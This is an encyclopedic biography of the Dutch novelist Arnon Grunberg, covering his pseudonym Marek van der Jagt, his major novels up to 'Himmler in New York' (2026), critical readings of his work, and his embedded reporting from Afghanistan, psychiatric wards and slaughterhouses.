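# Arnon Grunberg: novelist, columnist and embedded reporter

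## First books and the pseudonym Marek van der Jagt, 1990–2002

Arnon Grunberg (born in Amsterdam in 1971) is a Dutch novelist, essayist and journalist who has lived in New York since 1995. His best-known novels are *Blauwe maandagen* (1994) and *Tirza* (2006). Dutch readers also know him for the short daily column he wrote on a newspaper's front page for eight years, and for his reports on living for a while among soldiers, psychiatric patients or dining-car waiters. He became famous at twenty-three with his first novel. Six years later he published another novel as the debut of Marek van der Jagt, an invented young man from Vienna.

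### Family, school and Kasimir

Grunberg's parents, Hermann Grünberg and Hannelore Klein, were Jews from Berlin who only just survived the Second World War. His mother had been in Auschwitz. He grew up in the Rivierenbuurt, a district of Amsterdam, with a sister eight years older, and went to synagogue regularly until he was fifteen, according to the critic Ton Brouwers in the lexicon article *Arnon Grunberg*. The Vossius Gymnasium, an academic secondary school, expelled him in 1988, when he was seventeen.

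Grunberg wanted to be an actor, but the drama schools turned him down and he got only small parts in promotional films. He had more success writing for the stage. One of his scripts won a prize in 1988 and was staged professionally. In between, he worked in an office, delivered for pharmacies and sold advertisements for the Yellow Pages. *Het joodse posture van Arnon Grunberg* (Riksen, 2017), a Leiden master's thesis on how he presented himself as a writer, examines the letters he sent in these years to publishers, theatre makers, newspapers and well-known actors. In nearly all of them he asked for his work to be staged, printed or at least noticed.

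In 1990, at nineteen, he founded a publishing house, Kasimir. It specialised in "non-Aryan German literature", a phrase that used the Nazis' own category as a sales line. According to a Swiss magazine passage reprinted on *About*, the biographical page of his website, Grunberg answered the telephone in several voices, so that callers believed they had reached in turn the publisher, the company secretary and the head of marketing. Brouwers's bibliography lists *De Machiavellist*, a text by Grunberg published in Amsterdam in 1990 by a "Stichting Casimir", which looks like the same venture under another spelling. Kasimir never covered its costs and closed in 1993.

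By then he was writing the plays that his first novel grew out of. In *Rattewit* a mother, her son and a regular customer sit in a café beside a Jewish cemetery and talk past one another. The mother talks about the camps, while the other two talk about showers and sex. In the monologue *Grillroom* the same mother recalls that after the war the Red Cross told her that she had been murdered in November 1944. A girl had typed her name on the wrong list. The Red Cross told her that they were very busy and that such mistakes did slip in. Grunberg reused some passages of *Rattewit* in the novel word for word.

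### *Blauwe maandagen*

Grunberg wrote *Blauwe maandagen* ("Blue Mondays") because the publisher Nijgh & Van Ditmar pressed him to. It has five parts and follows its narrator at about sixteen, nineteen and twenty-two.

The short opening part is about the father, who probably dealt in stamps and never explained his business trips. After his death the family finds out that he had owned a riding school for disabled people in Berlin since 1965. It has long been unprofitable, and the son sells it. The second part goes back to the Vossius Gymnasium in the mid-1980s. The son plays truant, sells his schoolbooks to pay for restaurants, drinks in expensive bars with his girlfriend Rosie and loses her soon after they first sleep together. The school expels him over an obscene magazine. In the third part he takes his half-paralysed father to a pub in a wheelchair on Sundays. Both are drunk on the way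 home, and the son holds on to the chair to stay upright.

The fourth part, which once made up about half the book, takes place after the father's death. The son lives in a rented room and visits one prostitute after another. The sex leaves him mostly indifferent, but he always wants to know how the women came to the work. Finally he registers with an escort agency, Blue Moon, under the name Stephan, available to women up to the age of seventy. In the last part he waits on a Monday evening for his first client, and nobody rings. The title refers to the agency, the Monday and a Dutch expression in which doing something for "a blue Monday" means doing it for a very short time, as the narrator does with his jobs.

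The narrator goes unnamed for a long stretch before he turns out to be called Arnon Grunberg. His mother is called Hannelore, he goes to the author's school, and his sister has gone to Israel. Literary scholars speak of autofiction when author, narrator and main character share a name but the life in the book is at least partly made up. Riksen argues that these matching names had a lasting effect. Readers took the mother in the novel for Grunberg's own mother in Amsterdam, and they saw him as the spokesman for the children of survivors, a role he said he did not want.

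The tone in which he wrote about the war shocked people. When the history class watches *Shoah*, Claude Lanzmann's documentary about the murder of the Jews, the teacher excuses Arnon. He goes anyway, out of contrariness, and is annoyed by a girl who starts to cry. He has learned that the school respects Jewish holidays, so he invents some. He becomes furious with a group of women who want to convert to Judaism because Jews understand suffering so well. These scenes mock the reverence of bystanders. Others make dark comedy of his own family, as when the mother beats her choking husband on the head with a spoon and orders him to eat, or when she boasts that in Mauthausen she was the prettiest of the girls, "the little queen", and that even the SS thought so.

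Grunberg complained in a 1994 interview that critics were tiptoeing around the prostitutes in the book and therefore missed a connection with this little queen. Riksen and the Leiden professor Yra van Dijk, whose reading she follows, make that connection. In their reading, the son can't ask his mother what she did to stay alive, so he keeps asking prostitutes how they came to do what they do. Grunberg never states this in the novel, but the father talks of "street princesses" in the family who sold themselves to save their lives, and in *Grillroom* the mother remembers SS men throwing her slices of sausage because she was beautiful. These passages give the reading considerable support, and it also makes the second half of the book less aimless than many reviewers thought.

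Riksen cites a count of twenty reviews of the book in the major papers and weeklies within weeks. The publisher reprinted it three times in its first month, May 1994, and had reached the twelfth printing two years later and the twentieth by 2000. It won the Gouden Ezelsoor, for the best-selling literary debut, and the Anton Wachter Prize, which a jury awards every two years to the best first novel.

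Most critics praised the novel's supple style and its mixture of seriousness and jokes, according to Brouwers's article *Blauwe maandagen*, which is devoted to the book. The novelist Doeschka Meijsing found it uncontrollably funny and full of real feeling, and Tom van Deel called it a loving book in spite of everything that happens in it. The complaints were about its construction. Several reviewers thought the second half weaker, even dull, and Jessica Durlacher wrote that everything fizzled out, though she saw a splendid book hidden inside. Brouwers responds that the storytelling slackens because the narrator does. Grunberg may still have agreed with the critics, since for the fifteenth printing, in 1998, he moved the last chapter of the long fourth part into the fifth, which until then had been little more than an epilogue.

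### New York

In January 1995 he moved to a one-bedroom apartment in Holliswood, in Queens, New York. Some people at home thought he meant Hollywood, and he later wrote that he mostly didn't correct them.

In *Figuranten* ("Silent Extras", 1997), eighteen-year-old Ewald Krieg, who looks like Grunberg, wants to act. He and his friends Broccoli and Elvira set up "Operation Brando" to become Hollywood film stars. The plan fails, and Krieg ends up as an estate agent in New York. The book sold more than 100,000 copies. When NRC Handelsblad, the newspaper Grunberg wrote for, ran a review he disliked, he threatened to leave if the reviewer stayed. Another daily, Trouw, reported his anger on its front page.

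*Fantoompijn* ("Phantom Pain", 2000) has an older hero. Robert Mehlman is a second-rate writer in New York with seven credit cards, a psychotherapist wife and a number of affairs, who finally has a worldwide success with a Polish-Jewish cookbook subtitled *Cooking after Auschwitz*. His son says he found the story among his father's things. The novel won the AKO Prize, a major Dutch prize for a single book. The city of Rotterdam and a publisher then commissioned a modern version of Erasmus's *In Praise of Folly*, and the result, *De mensheid zij geprezen* ("Praised Be Mankind", 2001), won the Golden Owl, a Belgian prize, in 2002. Erasmus held up a mirror to mankind, but there is nothing to see in Grunberg's mirror, according to *Grunberg, Arnon*, an entry in DBNL, the digital library of Dutch literature.

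### Marek van der Jagt

As Reinjan Mulder, an editor at the publishing house De Geus, remembers it, Grunberg felt hunted by 1999 because his life and his books were about to become impossible to tell apart. In an earlier essay on Jerzy Kosinski, Grunberg had described the fury of readers who took *The Painted Bird*, a novel about a boy wandering through wartime Poland, for the author's own childhood and then learned that it wasn't. He thought that film stars have to invent themselves up to a point, but that writers are not allowed to. He therefore invented a writer who would produce the autobiographical novels in his place.

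Marek van der Jagt was a heteronym. The term refers to an invented author with his own biography, and usually his own habits and opinions, rather than just another name for the real author. According to his biography, Van der Jagt was born in Vienna to a Dutch father and a German-speaking mother, and had studied philosophy and worked in a chemist's shop there. The publicity photograph showed someone other than Grunberg. At De Geus, only Mulder knew that Grunberg was the author, and the two kept up the pretence even in their letters to each other, with a postal address in Vienna and appointments there that never took place.

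Building Van der Jagt's reputation took a lot of work because he could not appear at readings, interviews or bookshops, as new authors normally do. Mulder also could not recommend him by saying that he wrote like Grunberg, a comparison any other beginner would have loved. So Mulder and Grunberg first built the reputation in print. An early version of the opening chapter appeared in 1999 in *Gezichten*, an anthology of young authors who had grown up "between two cultures". Further chapters went to literary magazines, including De Gids. Van der Jagt also wrote columns for the VPRO Gids and NRC Handelsblad, both of which Grunberg already contributed to.

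*De geschiedenis van mijn kaalheid* ("The Story of My Baldness") came out in 2000. Its narrator, a Viennese boy named Marek van der Jagt, is looking for wild love and learns from two girls from Luxembourg that his penis is unusually small. He becomes obsessed with this, and the obsession eventually makes him lose his hair. His mother, flamboyant and unfaithful, sometimes forgets for days that she has children. When she dies in the mountains, Marek believes he pushed her, but everyone else insists that she fell. As in *Blauwe maandagen*, the author, narrator and hero share a name, but this time no such person existed. It took years before anyone noticed that the face on the cover belonged to Fernando Pessoa, the Portuguese poet who wrote under dozens of heteronyms.

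The novel won the Anton Wachter Prize, but Van der Jagt did not collect it, and in October 2000 NRC Handelsblad reported that he was Grunberg. *Arnon Grunberg*, a profile on a Dutch website about literary history, lists the features of the style that gave him away: short sentences, strong dialogue, very short paragraphs, witty digressions and absurd comparisons, such as one that likens reality, for Marek's mother, to a station concourse she has to get through. In 2001 the critic Ton Anbeek compared the book with *Fantoompijn*, came to the same conclusion, and wrote that Grunberg had for a moment been an immigrant in his own country.

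Sources disagree on whether the prize was withdrawn. Riksen writes that it was, once the real author became known, but calls Grunberg a double winner a few pages later. Grunberg's own site and the reference works list the prize as won, and the site adds that no one before him had won it twice. The withdrawal is therefore doubtful, but there must have been some trouble with the jury, because Van der Jagt wrote to them in 2000: "You intended to honour my book, not my existence."

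Neither man confessed, and Van der Jagt went on publishing. In 2002 he wrote *Monogaam*, the official essay for the national Book Week, about a man who wins countless women by being submissive and finds that his one monogamous relationship is with his loneliness. His second novel, *Gstaad 95-98*, published the same year, follows a boy and his thieving mother who move from place to place under new names. The boy passes himself off as a dentist and later as a wine expert. Guests travelled to the launch in Vienna in hired railway carriages, and on the way they received a letter in which the author mentioned that some people considered him fictional. In Vienna, Grunberg was at the signing table and gave the speech. In May 2002 he formally confirmed that he was Van der Jagt, having decided that he had better continue his "mendacious life" under his own name. That year a German jury gave him the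 NRW Literature Prize for all his translated books, including Van der Jagt's.

Grunberg says the heteronym made him braver. In 2005 he said that as Marek he could let go of the direct link with autobiography and with the Jewish past, and he has also claimed that nobody can understand the step from *Fantoompijn* to his next novel, *De asielzoeker* (2003), without Van der Jagt. Riksen thinks the escape failed. Marek's mother is another damaged, unreachable woman, the novel is set in Vienna, and the fantasies of castration recall circumcision and Freud. Late in the book Marek can't tell whether his father has hissed *rotjong* at him, "rotten boy", or *rotjood*, "rotten Jew". Riksen also connects an old suitcase the mother leaves behind with the suitcases of Holocaust memorials, and concludes from the suitcase and the hissed word that the mother is Jewish and probably a survivor.

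The suitcase is weak evidence for that, and one misheard word makes the mother's origins only a possibility. Still, she clearly resembles the mother in *Blauwe maandagen*, and anyone who could recognise the prose could recognise her too. Grunberg had changed the life story but kept the style and the family. The pseudonym did give him some months in which reviewers could not compare the mother in the book with his real mother in Amsterdam, and that may have been enough for a writer who had already published his first novel.

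Van der Jagt returned once more, in 2005, with an essay on Otto Weininger, the Viennese philosopher of Jewish birth who wrote against the Jews. Van der Jagt argues that a person who wants to be rid of his Jewish identity can do so only by dying, and in the last footnote he is dead himself.

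## The major novels and prizes, 2003–2026

Grunberg sees a clear break in his work at *De asielzoeker* ("The Asylum Seeker", 2003), the first novel he published after admitting that he was Marek van der Jagt. Until then he had mostly written about boys and young men trying to escape their families. From this novel on, his heroes are usually grown men with a profession, a household and somebody who depends on them, and he tells their stories in the third person.

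### *De asielzoeker*

Brouwers finds in all of Grunberg's work a distrust of anything resembling an illusion, promise or ideal. Christian Beck, the hero of *De asielzoeker*, has made that distrust his mission. He used to be a writer, and he sent friends and acquaintances letters about the hopelessness of existence, some sneering, some charming. Then he noticed that he had tapped a blind rage in himself that was better left alone. He now translates instruction manuals for household appliances, wants nothing for himself and devotes himself to the happiness of his girlfriend, whom he calls the Bird.

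For a time they live in Eilat, an Israeli resort, where the Bird takes pity on strangers, especially battered ones, and Beck visits a brothel. Sosha, a thin Eastern European immigrant covered in scabs, works there. She goads him, and he puts out her eye, but no court convicts him. Back in Europe, the Bird turns out to have incurable cancer. She marries an Algerian whose asylum claim has failed, so that he can stay, and Beck tolerates the resulting triangle. He also arranges for two French farm women to teach her to make goat's cheese. As a young man, Beck wrote a story about an attack on Yab Yum, a well-known brothel in Amsterdam. When somebody really attacks it, a television talk show tries to blame him, and he loses his good name.

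Grunberg largely presents Beck as Beck sees himself, and much of the comedy comes from what Beck mentions only in passing. Beck makes the Bird "countless litres" of strawberry juice and sometimes travels an hour by train to get the fruit. He sees himself as a man who knows what others need, and adds in an aside that he naturally can't meet needs that are too large. The Bird tells him that his care is very good and that she can have whatever she wants, "except you".

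A second story may lie under this one. Van Dijk (2018), in *Afgrond zonder vangnet*, her book on the whole oeuvre, reads the novels from *De asielzoeker* onwards as allegories in which older stories show through the present one. Sosha is an exploited migrant in the Israel of 2003 and also resembles a starved camp prisoner. In an earlier essay, *Arnon Grunberg, de uitverkoren auteur*, Van Dijk pointed out that Beck travels from Israel to Germany to Amsterdam, the reverse of the route his parents took or would have liked to take. Grunberg never says outright that Beck is the child of survivors. But Beck's guilt is older than anything he has done, and he went looking for a crime to match it, like someone who finds a button and has a coat made to go with it. That comparison supports Van Dijk's reading better than Sosha's scabs do.

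In 2004 the novel won Grunberg his second AKO Prize and the F. Bordewijk Prize, which is also awarded for a single book. The AKO jury called it shocking, amusing and touching, and praised the way he took apart the foundations of bourgeois life. Sana Valiulina joked in her essay *De asielzoeker* (2006) that the Berlin Wall might still be standing if communist leaders had dared to hand the book out across the Eastern Bloc, because no one could wish for better propaganda against Western freedom.

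### *De joodse messias* and *Tirza*

*De joodse messias* ("The Jewish Messiah", 2004) is deliberately much cruder. Xavier Radek, a schoolboy in Basel whose grandfather served the SS enthusiastically, wants a movement of his own to believe in. He chooses Zionism and decides to console the Jews, at first by writing the Great Yiddish Novel, according to *The Jewish Messiah*, a summary by the Nederlands Letterenfonds, the Dutch literature fund. He becomes prime minister of Israel, haggles with a Hamas leader over how many victims each side may claim, and blows up the world from a bunker. An essay in De Lage Landen (2016) treats the book as a counterpart to *Mein Kampf*, since Xavier and Hitler both come to power in a foreign country and start a world war. The reviewer in The Forward's *What if Hitler Were a Jewish Supremacist?* took the idea to be that a Hitler reborn on the Jewish side might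 go unnoticed until it was too late.

*Tirza* (2006) looks like a quiet domestic novel for most of its length. Jörgen Hofmeester is an editor whose publishing house no longer needs him. His wife walked out, and for years he has brought up his daughter Tirza on his own. He cooks sushi and panna cotta for her when she is anorexic, and he remembers dancing round the room with her when she was a baby. He is convinced she is extraordinarily gifted. When his wife returns, she accuses him of having poisoned the child. She says there was always a cello lesson, a swimming lesson, a reading from the Russian classics or a trip to buy wine.

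Tirza leaves for Namibia with her boyfriend, and in the last part Hofmeester goes there to look for her. He drinks gin, which he calls a medicine against shame. The reader learns only then that he killed them both after finding them making love on a table that held a Koran and a Monopoly set. Grunberg has kept so close to Hofmeester's thoughts that the reader has joined a search for a girl who is already dead. In *A book editor unleashes the beast within in Arnon Grunberg's 'Tirza'*, a review of Sam Garrett's English translation, Silverman (2013) compared the twist to a land mine going off.

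In *Tirza*, Hofmeester loves a daughter he has largely made up, and he destroys the real one when she turns out to have a body and a will of her own. The Koran adds a political side to the novel. Thomas de Veen, a critic at NRC, reads it as both a personal tragedy and a novel about the aftermath of 11 September 2001, in which Hofmeester stands for a West that feels superior, fears Islam and wants revenge.

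*Tirza* won the Golden Owl in 2007 and the Libris Prize, a leading Dutch award for a single book. In 2010 it came first in a poll by the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* on the novels of the new century, and Rudolf van den Berg's film adaptation was released that year.

### From *Onze oom* to *De dood in Taormina*

Grunberg spent time with Dutch troops in Afghanistan before publishing *Onze oom* ("Our Uncle", 2008). Major Anthony, an officer in an unnamed South American country, goes to arrest a couple at night. His nervous corporal shoots them, and Anthony takes their small daughter Lina home to his wife as if their own baby had finally arrived. She is furious, so he locks her in a cupboard. Rebels later sentence Anthony to starve to death, and Lina becomes their leader's mistress.

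In *Huid en haar* ("Skin and Hair", 2010), the economist Roland Oberstein can't stop working for anybody. He also studies the murder of the Jews, and Van Dijk's *Uitblinken in overleven* quotes him calling this "a hobby that got out of hand". His girlfriend Violet tries to get a serious answer out of him on the telephone while he keeps typing and says "type type type" to prove it. The call takes more than ten pages. An essay in De Lage Landen (2014) defends the length, arguing that one page would have made a perfect sketch of the couple and three slightly too many, but that at ten the repetition itself becomes the joke.

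*De man zonder ziekte* (2012) appeared in English only in August 2026, as *Man Without Illness*. According to FictionDB's *Man Without Illness* (2026), the hero is Samarendra Ambani, a Swiss architect who believes that buildings improve people's lives. He travels to Baghdad to design an opera house, where his hosts falsely accuse him, torture him and throw him out. Grunberg published the novella *Het bestand* in 2015.

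*Moedervlekken* ("Birthmarks", 2016) is about a psychiatrist, Kadoke, who cannot let go of his dead mother and in a sense lives with her ghost. He returns in *Bezette gebieden* ("Occupied Territories", 2020), which takes him to the West Bank. *Goede mannen* ("Good Men", 2018) is about a fireman with nothing but "stubborn bad luck", whom Van Dijk calls a modern Job. Part of it draws on Grunberg's own search for a bride in southern Ukraine, which he made with the help of an American company. *De dood in Taormina* (2021), whose title recalls Thomas Mann's *Death in Venice*, seems to have been his last novel for five years.

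In 2009 Grunberg received the Constantijn Huygens Prize for his oeuvre, as the youngest winner in its history. In 2017 he received the Gouden Ganzenveer ("Golden Quill"), which honours people who have been important to the written word in Dutch. In December 2021 he was named the winner of the 2022 P.C. Hooft Prize, the leading Dutch oeuvre prize, for his narrative prose. Later in 2022 he won the Johannes Vermeer Prize, the Dutch state prize for the arts.

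### *Himmler in New York*

*Himmler in New York* came out on 3 November 2026. Its hero, H, pronounced the American way, "Aitch", is a great-nephew of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and treats the surname as a punishment. He designs stamps because he thinks a stamp designer can do very little harm. His Jewish wife, Soshanna, designs banknotes. They live in New York with their three-year-old son Yehuda, whom H secretly calls his last Jew. H believes he has dealt with his family's past. According to the publisher's website, he says he studied it, humbly accepted it and then shook it off, as a cow shakes off flies with its tail.

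The novel opens in Philadelphia, where H and Yehuda are looking at houses. H's parents-in-law soon call from Israel to say that Hamas abducted Soshanna from the Nova music festival on 7 October 2023. After finding out about H's affair with Talia, a librarian who is also Jewish, she had gone to stay with her parents and then to the festival, hoping to get over the betrayal by dancing. H concludes that he has sent a Jewish woman to her death out of greed.

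H then mainly waits, keeping up the daily routine for the boy's sake. He writes Soshanna laconic letters about nothing much and puts them in a drawer, while Yehuda makes a drawing for his mother every day and becomes fascinated by tunnels. Grunberg breaks up this routine with flashbacks to H's first meetings with the two women. In a review for the literary site Tzum, Guus Bauer (2026) admires the easy-going reflections in these pages and finds the passages in which H seems about to break down moving. H would be suspicious of that response, because he thinks there is something false, almost fascist, in too much emotion.

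Talia starts to see the affair as a relationship. She keeps diaries and plans a book that will connect H with his great-uncle. H wonders whether she only ever wanted to comfort a mass murderer's relative, and he can't bear the thought. He doesn't understand his own motives any better. He wanted a Jewish child before he had met a woman to have one with, perhaps to play a trick on history that has since gone badly wrong.

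Peppelenbos (2026) reported in *Arnon Grunberg en Jezus denderen de bestsellerlijst binnen* that the book entered the Dutch bestseller list at number five. De Veen gave it five out of five in NRC and called it perhaps Grunberg's best novel, ahead of *Tirza*. He thought Grunberg had done for 7 October what he did earlier for 11 September, by turning enormous questions about guilt, loyalty and punishment into the troubles of one household. Van Bruggen (2026) set this review beside two others in *Thomas de Veen vindt het 'wurgend-dwingende' Himmler in New York*. Bo van Houwelingen praised the book in de Volkskrant, but asked whether she was missing something when a very explicit sex scene didn't make her think of Gaza. Rob Schouten of Trouw found the build-up exceptionally strong but the ending over the top, which he considered a habit of Grunberg's, and advised readers to stop at page 300.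 The book has 416 pages, according to MdNL's *'Himmler in New York' van Arnon Grunberg* (2026).

Podcast critics were less impressed than De Veen. In *Boeken FM geeft Himmler in New York van Arnon Grunberg een 7,6* (2026), Peppelenbos lists marks of 6.8, 7 and 9 out of ten, the last from Marja Pruis, who had played a part in Grunberg's debut. In *De Nieuwe Contrabas buigt zich over de nieuwe Grunberg*, Peppelenbos (2026) reports that a presenter on another programme revealed a group chat message from his colleague Chrétien Breukers, who had written that the novel made him throw up. Peppelenbos expressed some sympathy for Breukers.

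### Care or provocation

Critics who think these books are good still disagree about their subject. Van Dijk (2013), in *Oneindig verantwoordelijk* ("Infinitely Responsible"), puts care at the centre, while admitting that it is hardly the first word that comes to mind. Somebody in a Grunberg novel always needs something, from swimming lessons to nappies. The hero feels obliged to help, can't really do so, and often ends up resorting to violence. Van Dijk, who was in Grunberg's class at primary school, traces this pattern back to *Blauwe maandagen*, where the son shaves his father and is most hurt by his own inability to love people enough.

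Van Dijk draws on the French philosopher Maurice Blanchot to explain why care turns violent. Blanchot distinguished ways of relating to another person. One can try to make the other identical to oneself, merge with the other, or accept that the other remains a stranger. Hofmeester does the first. Van Dijk even argues that Hofmeester's indifferent wife behaves more ethically than he does, because she at least sees who Tirza is.

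Jaap Goedegebuure (2010) places Grunberg in the tradition of the grotesque, beside Céline and Houellebecq. In his view, Grunberg mixes the trivial and the tragic, as when a dying woman learns to make goat's cheese, to provoke conventional morality, and wants to convince readers that only the naive still believe in human dignity. But Goedegebuure adds that such attacks keep the need for morality alive. He reads *Onze oom* as a parable about people who invent idols to fill their empty lives, and sees Grunberg becoming a critic of culture in it. Other critics went further and called the novel moralistic.

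The strawberry juice in *De asielzoeker* supports Van Dijk's reading. It is not shocking, and a writer who only wanted to provoke would not need the hour in the train or the Bird's sad reply. The blinding of Sosha fits either reading. In *Tirza* the provocation depends on the care, because without hundreds of pages on Hofmeester's cooking and worrying, the murder would be an ordinary horror. But the Koran and the Monopoly set have little to do with looking after a daughter. Grunberg put them on that table to provoke his readers about Islam and money.

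*Himmler in New York* appeared long after both critics had formed their views, so it is a fairer test of those views. "My last Jew" is plainly a provocation, but H says it about a child he looks after every day. His quarrel with Talia is very close to Van Dijk's argument. He accuses her of treating him as an object, she swears that she observed him only as a human being, and he fears that he has himself used Soshanna as an object of study. Like Beck's juice, the letters in the drawer are attentive, regular and no use to the woman they are meant for.

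The weakness of Van Dijk's reading is that almost anything confirms it. She can take a hero's cooking as a sign that the book is about care, and his killing as a sign that it is about the failure of care. She also says she is leaving aside the relation between text and reader, which is where Goedegebuure looks for the provocation, so the two partly answer different questions. The charge of moralism is harder to sustain for these three novels. A moralist would make the punishment fit the crime, but Beck goes unpunished for the eye and suffers for a story, and H torments himself over an abduction that Hamas carried out.

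## Embedded reporting and the daily newspaper column

In the summer of 2006, the year *Tirza* was published, Grunberg flew to Afghanistan with the Dutch army and wrote about the trip for NRC Handelsblad, beginning a series called *Grunberg onder de mensen* ("Grunberg Among the People"). Maxim Gorky had once advised the young Isaac Babel to become a better writer by going out among people, and Babel later wrote about the Soviet-Polish war of 1920. Grunberg, who counts Babel among his models, decided at thirty-five to take the same advice.

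### Access, time and the first person

Grunberg gained access to military places mostly by asking. A spokeswoman for the Dutch defence ministry accompanied him to Afghanistan and back, and he told the magazine Word Riot that he thought of visiting Guantánamo Bay because he knew the camp admitted journalists. Civilian institutions took more persuading. In *Return*, a post on his blog, Grunberg describes meeting the managers and doctors of a psychiatric hospital near Antwerp, where he wanted to live on a ward and have every treatment except medication. The director asked what the hospital would get in return. Grunberg offered a writing workshop, but the staff wanted a frank account of how the place worked and what had irritated him. They planned to put him with patients preparing to return to society, and promised to prepare him as well.

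He spent two weeks there in the summer of 2013 and returned later for the evaluation (*Belgium*, 2013, on his website). On the sixth day he reported in *Boat* that some patients had given a poetry reading. A psychologist also read some fairly erotic poems of their own, which Grunberg at first assumed were by patients too ill to perform.

Grunberg also worked in places where nobody knew who he was. In 2007 he spent three weeks cleaning rooms and laying out the breakfast buffet in a Bavarian hotel under the name Anton Morsink, and in 2008 he served in Swiss dining cars. Van Dijk distinguishes these jobs from his stays with suburban families, who knew he was watching and seemed to enjoy having an audience. NRC Handelsblad gave him no instructions, except to ask him once to delete the word "undercover", because officially its reporters don't work undercover.

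Grunberg explained his rules to Frank Harbers in *Between Fact and Fiction* (2010), an interview for a journal of literary journalism. He saw no need for long stays, because whether you clean hotel rooms for three weeks, three years or your whole life, he said, the extra gain is negligible. That is true of making beds, but someone who knows when he will leave learns little about having to stay. By 2020 he was less comfortable with this approach. In the preface to *Slachters en psychiaters*, his second collection of reports, he wrote that the writer's coming and going makes the work delicate, and that he had become increasingly aware of the moral dilemmas.

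He was also ambivalent about taking part. He told Harbers that the observer is always an outsider, because a person who takes part isn't looking. Yet the year before, he had taken a crash course in massage because, he said, he wanted to feel as well as see. He found it hard to get work in the Netherlands without a diploma, so he spent a summer as a masseur at a run-down Romanian spa.

Grunberg appears in nearly every scene of his reporting, while news reporters usually keep themselves out of the story. He considers his method more accurate. For him, journalism's one commandment is not to invent anything. A war correspondent once told him that he made up easier names for people in the Balkans because their real names were so complicated. Grunberg thought the man should have written that he couldn't understand the name and hadn't dared to ask again. Using the first person this way shows readers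 where the reporter's knowledge stops. It also changes what counts as news. Grunberg said that any paper would report a roadside bomb in Afghanistan, but he would also report a soldier choosing panties for his girlfriend.

Embedded reporting was expensive. NRC paid Grunberg 350 euros for a short daily piece and 1,200 for a long one, so a trip to Iraq that produced twenty-five short pieces and one long one earned just under 10,000 euros. He had spent about 17,000 dollars on guards and protected transport for the part of his last trip when he was not with the army. Sales to foreign papers sometimes made up the difference. Otherwise his income from novels covered it, which he thought fair because the journeys were "the novelist's oxygen mask". According to a report in the literary journal *Vooys*, the critic Thomas Vaessens argued that the journalism mainly serves the novels, and Grunberg agreed.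 The clearest example is the novel *Onze oom*.

### Kandahar, 2006

Grunberg stayed with Dutch troops in Afghanistan twice, in the summer of 2006 and in October 2007. In January 2007 he visited Guantánamo Bay, the American detention camp in Cuba. *Guantánamo Bay* (2007) records that his seven articles about the camp appeared that February and March, and Van Dijk notes that he later called for a debate about the public's "selective indifference" to it. According to *Grunberg onder de mensen* (2006), his website's list of the reports, he was embedded with the U.S. Army in Iraq in May 2008 and returned to Iraq in February and March 2009.

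Grunberg's first war report, titled *Afghanistan* in English, is unusually slow. The plane can't land at Kabul and takes everyone back to the Emirates, where two hundred soldiers have lunch in a luxury hotel. Sergeant Jordy, on his third tour, has brought a cheese slicer because last time his comrades hacked off thick pieces with their pocketknives. Lieutenant-Colonel Nico commands a tank battalion but is going without his tanks, to talk to the population. He speaks of tanks so tenderly that Grunberg begins to love them too. When another journalist asks Grunberg what his angle is, he mumbles something about the person behind the soldier, and tells the reader that this always works. He is really looking for something he found in Babel, who wrote of war as a "tempestuous prelude to happiness".

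The report changes from the past tense to the present when Grunberg reaches Afghanistan. Kandahar Air Field has a Burger King and a Pizza Hut, but it is short of doughnuts. The major who shows him round in a jeep has never been to the city of Kandahar, because leaving the camp is too dangerous. Grunberg watches from a hilltop at the gate as soldiers check the Afghan workers, and notices that from up there, behind a machine gun, the Afghans look a little less human than "us". Later he goes shopping with Sergeant Michel, who carries a pair of his Hungarian girlfriend's panties in his breast pocket in case something happens to him. Michel blushes and takes them out to get the size right.

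On the last evening the report covers, a rocket whistles over the camp. Grunberg waits for the siren to confirm it. A major puts a helmet on him, takes it off to get him into his flak jacket, puts it back on and orders him under the bed. There is no room there, so he lies on top of it and feels a joy he has never known. The report ends: "They want to kill me, therefore I am." Grunberg admits that being shot at can be flattering, which a news agency would have left out of its report of one rocket and no casualties.

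The drawback of embedding is that Afghans barely appear in the reporting. The only one who speaks is an interpreter on the flight out, who tells Grunberg that a seat is taken. Nico says the army has picked up signals that the population is pleased with the Dutch. Grunberg would like to know how, but it doesn't seem the right moment to ask. A reporter who was not travelling with Nico could have asked him or tried to find out independently.

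### The slaughterhouse, 2016

For the civilian counterpart to his military reporting, Grunberg worked in several slaughterhouses in the Netherlands and Germany in the summer of 2016. NRC Handelsblad ran the series from 10 to 25 August (*The Netherlands / Germany*, 2016), and the British magazine Granta printed it in January 2018.

Grunberg had prepared for nausea by eating a lot every morning and carrying muesli bars. Blood on an empty stomach had once made him feel faint on an American base in Iraq, and he did not want to disgrace himself after the trouble of getting in. *Erotiek en slachthuis* ("Eroticism and the Slaughterhouse"), a column about the stay, describes the first death, at a small abattoir in North Holland whose owner, Bob, hid nothing from him. Somebody stunned a piglet, and almost at once it was hanging by its hind legs with its throat cut. Grunberg had to step aside to keep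 the blood off his notebook. He saw a dozen more die that morning, perhaps two dozen, and ate a muesli bar in the coffee break. Instead of nausea, he felt an aggressive sexual excitement, which wore off after a few days as he got used to the killing. For a short while he could not imagine life without slaughtering, just as he had once been unable to imagine life without hotel beds.

As in Kandahar, Grunberg arrives at the slaughterhouse expecting one reaction and has to report a more embarrassing one. In Kandahar he was a guest in a borrowed helmet, but the slaughterhouse put him to work after he had written portraits of the slaughterers, one of whom struck him as a Taoist and another as Chaplin in *Modern Times*. He gently drove pigs to the lift that took them to be stunned. Doing this work makes it harder for him to look down on anybody in the report. He concluded that the animals' lives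 are more of a problem than their deaths. He became neither an activist nor a vegetarian, as Eclectica (2018) noted in its review of the Granta issue, and has since called himself a "sinful carnivore".

### Two collections and the question of the hosts

*Kamermeisjes en soldaten* ("Chambermaids and Soldiers", 2009; Grunberg dates it to 2008) contains his reports from 2006 to 2008. Besides the armies and the hotel, they cover Mennonites in Paraguay, the aftermath of Peru's civil war and a Dutch political party for paedophiles. *Slachters en psychiaters* ("Slaughterers and Psychiatrists", 2021) covers the years from 2009 to 2020, when his subjects gradually shifted from soldiers to people who look after others. For a 2015 report, he followed a psychiatrist from Rotterdam's crisis service through the city at night. The man reminded him of a priest who has lost his faith but won't abandon his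 parish, and became a source for Kadoke in *Moedervlekken*. Grunberg thinks this may have been the turning point, when the work first began to trouble him.

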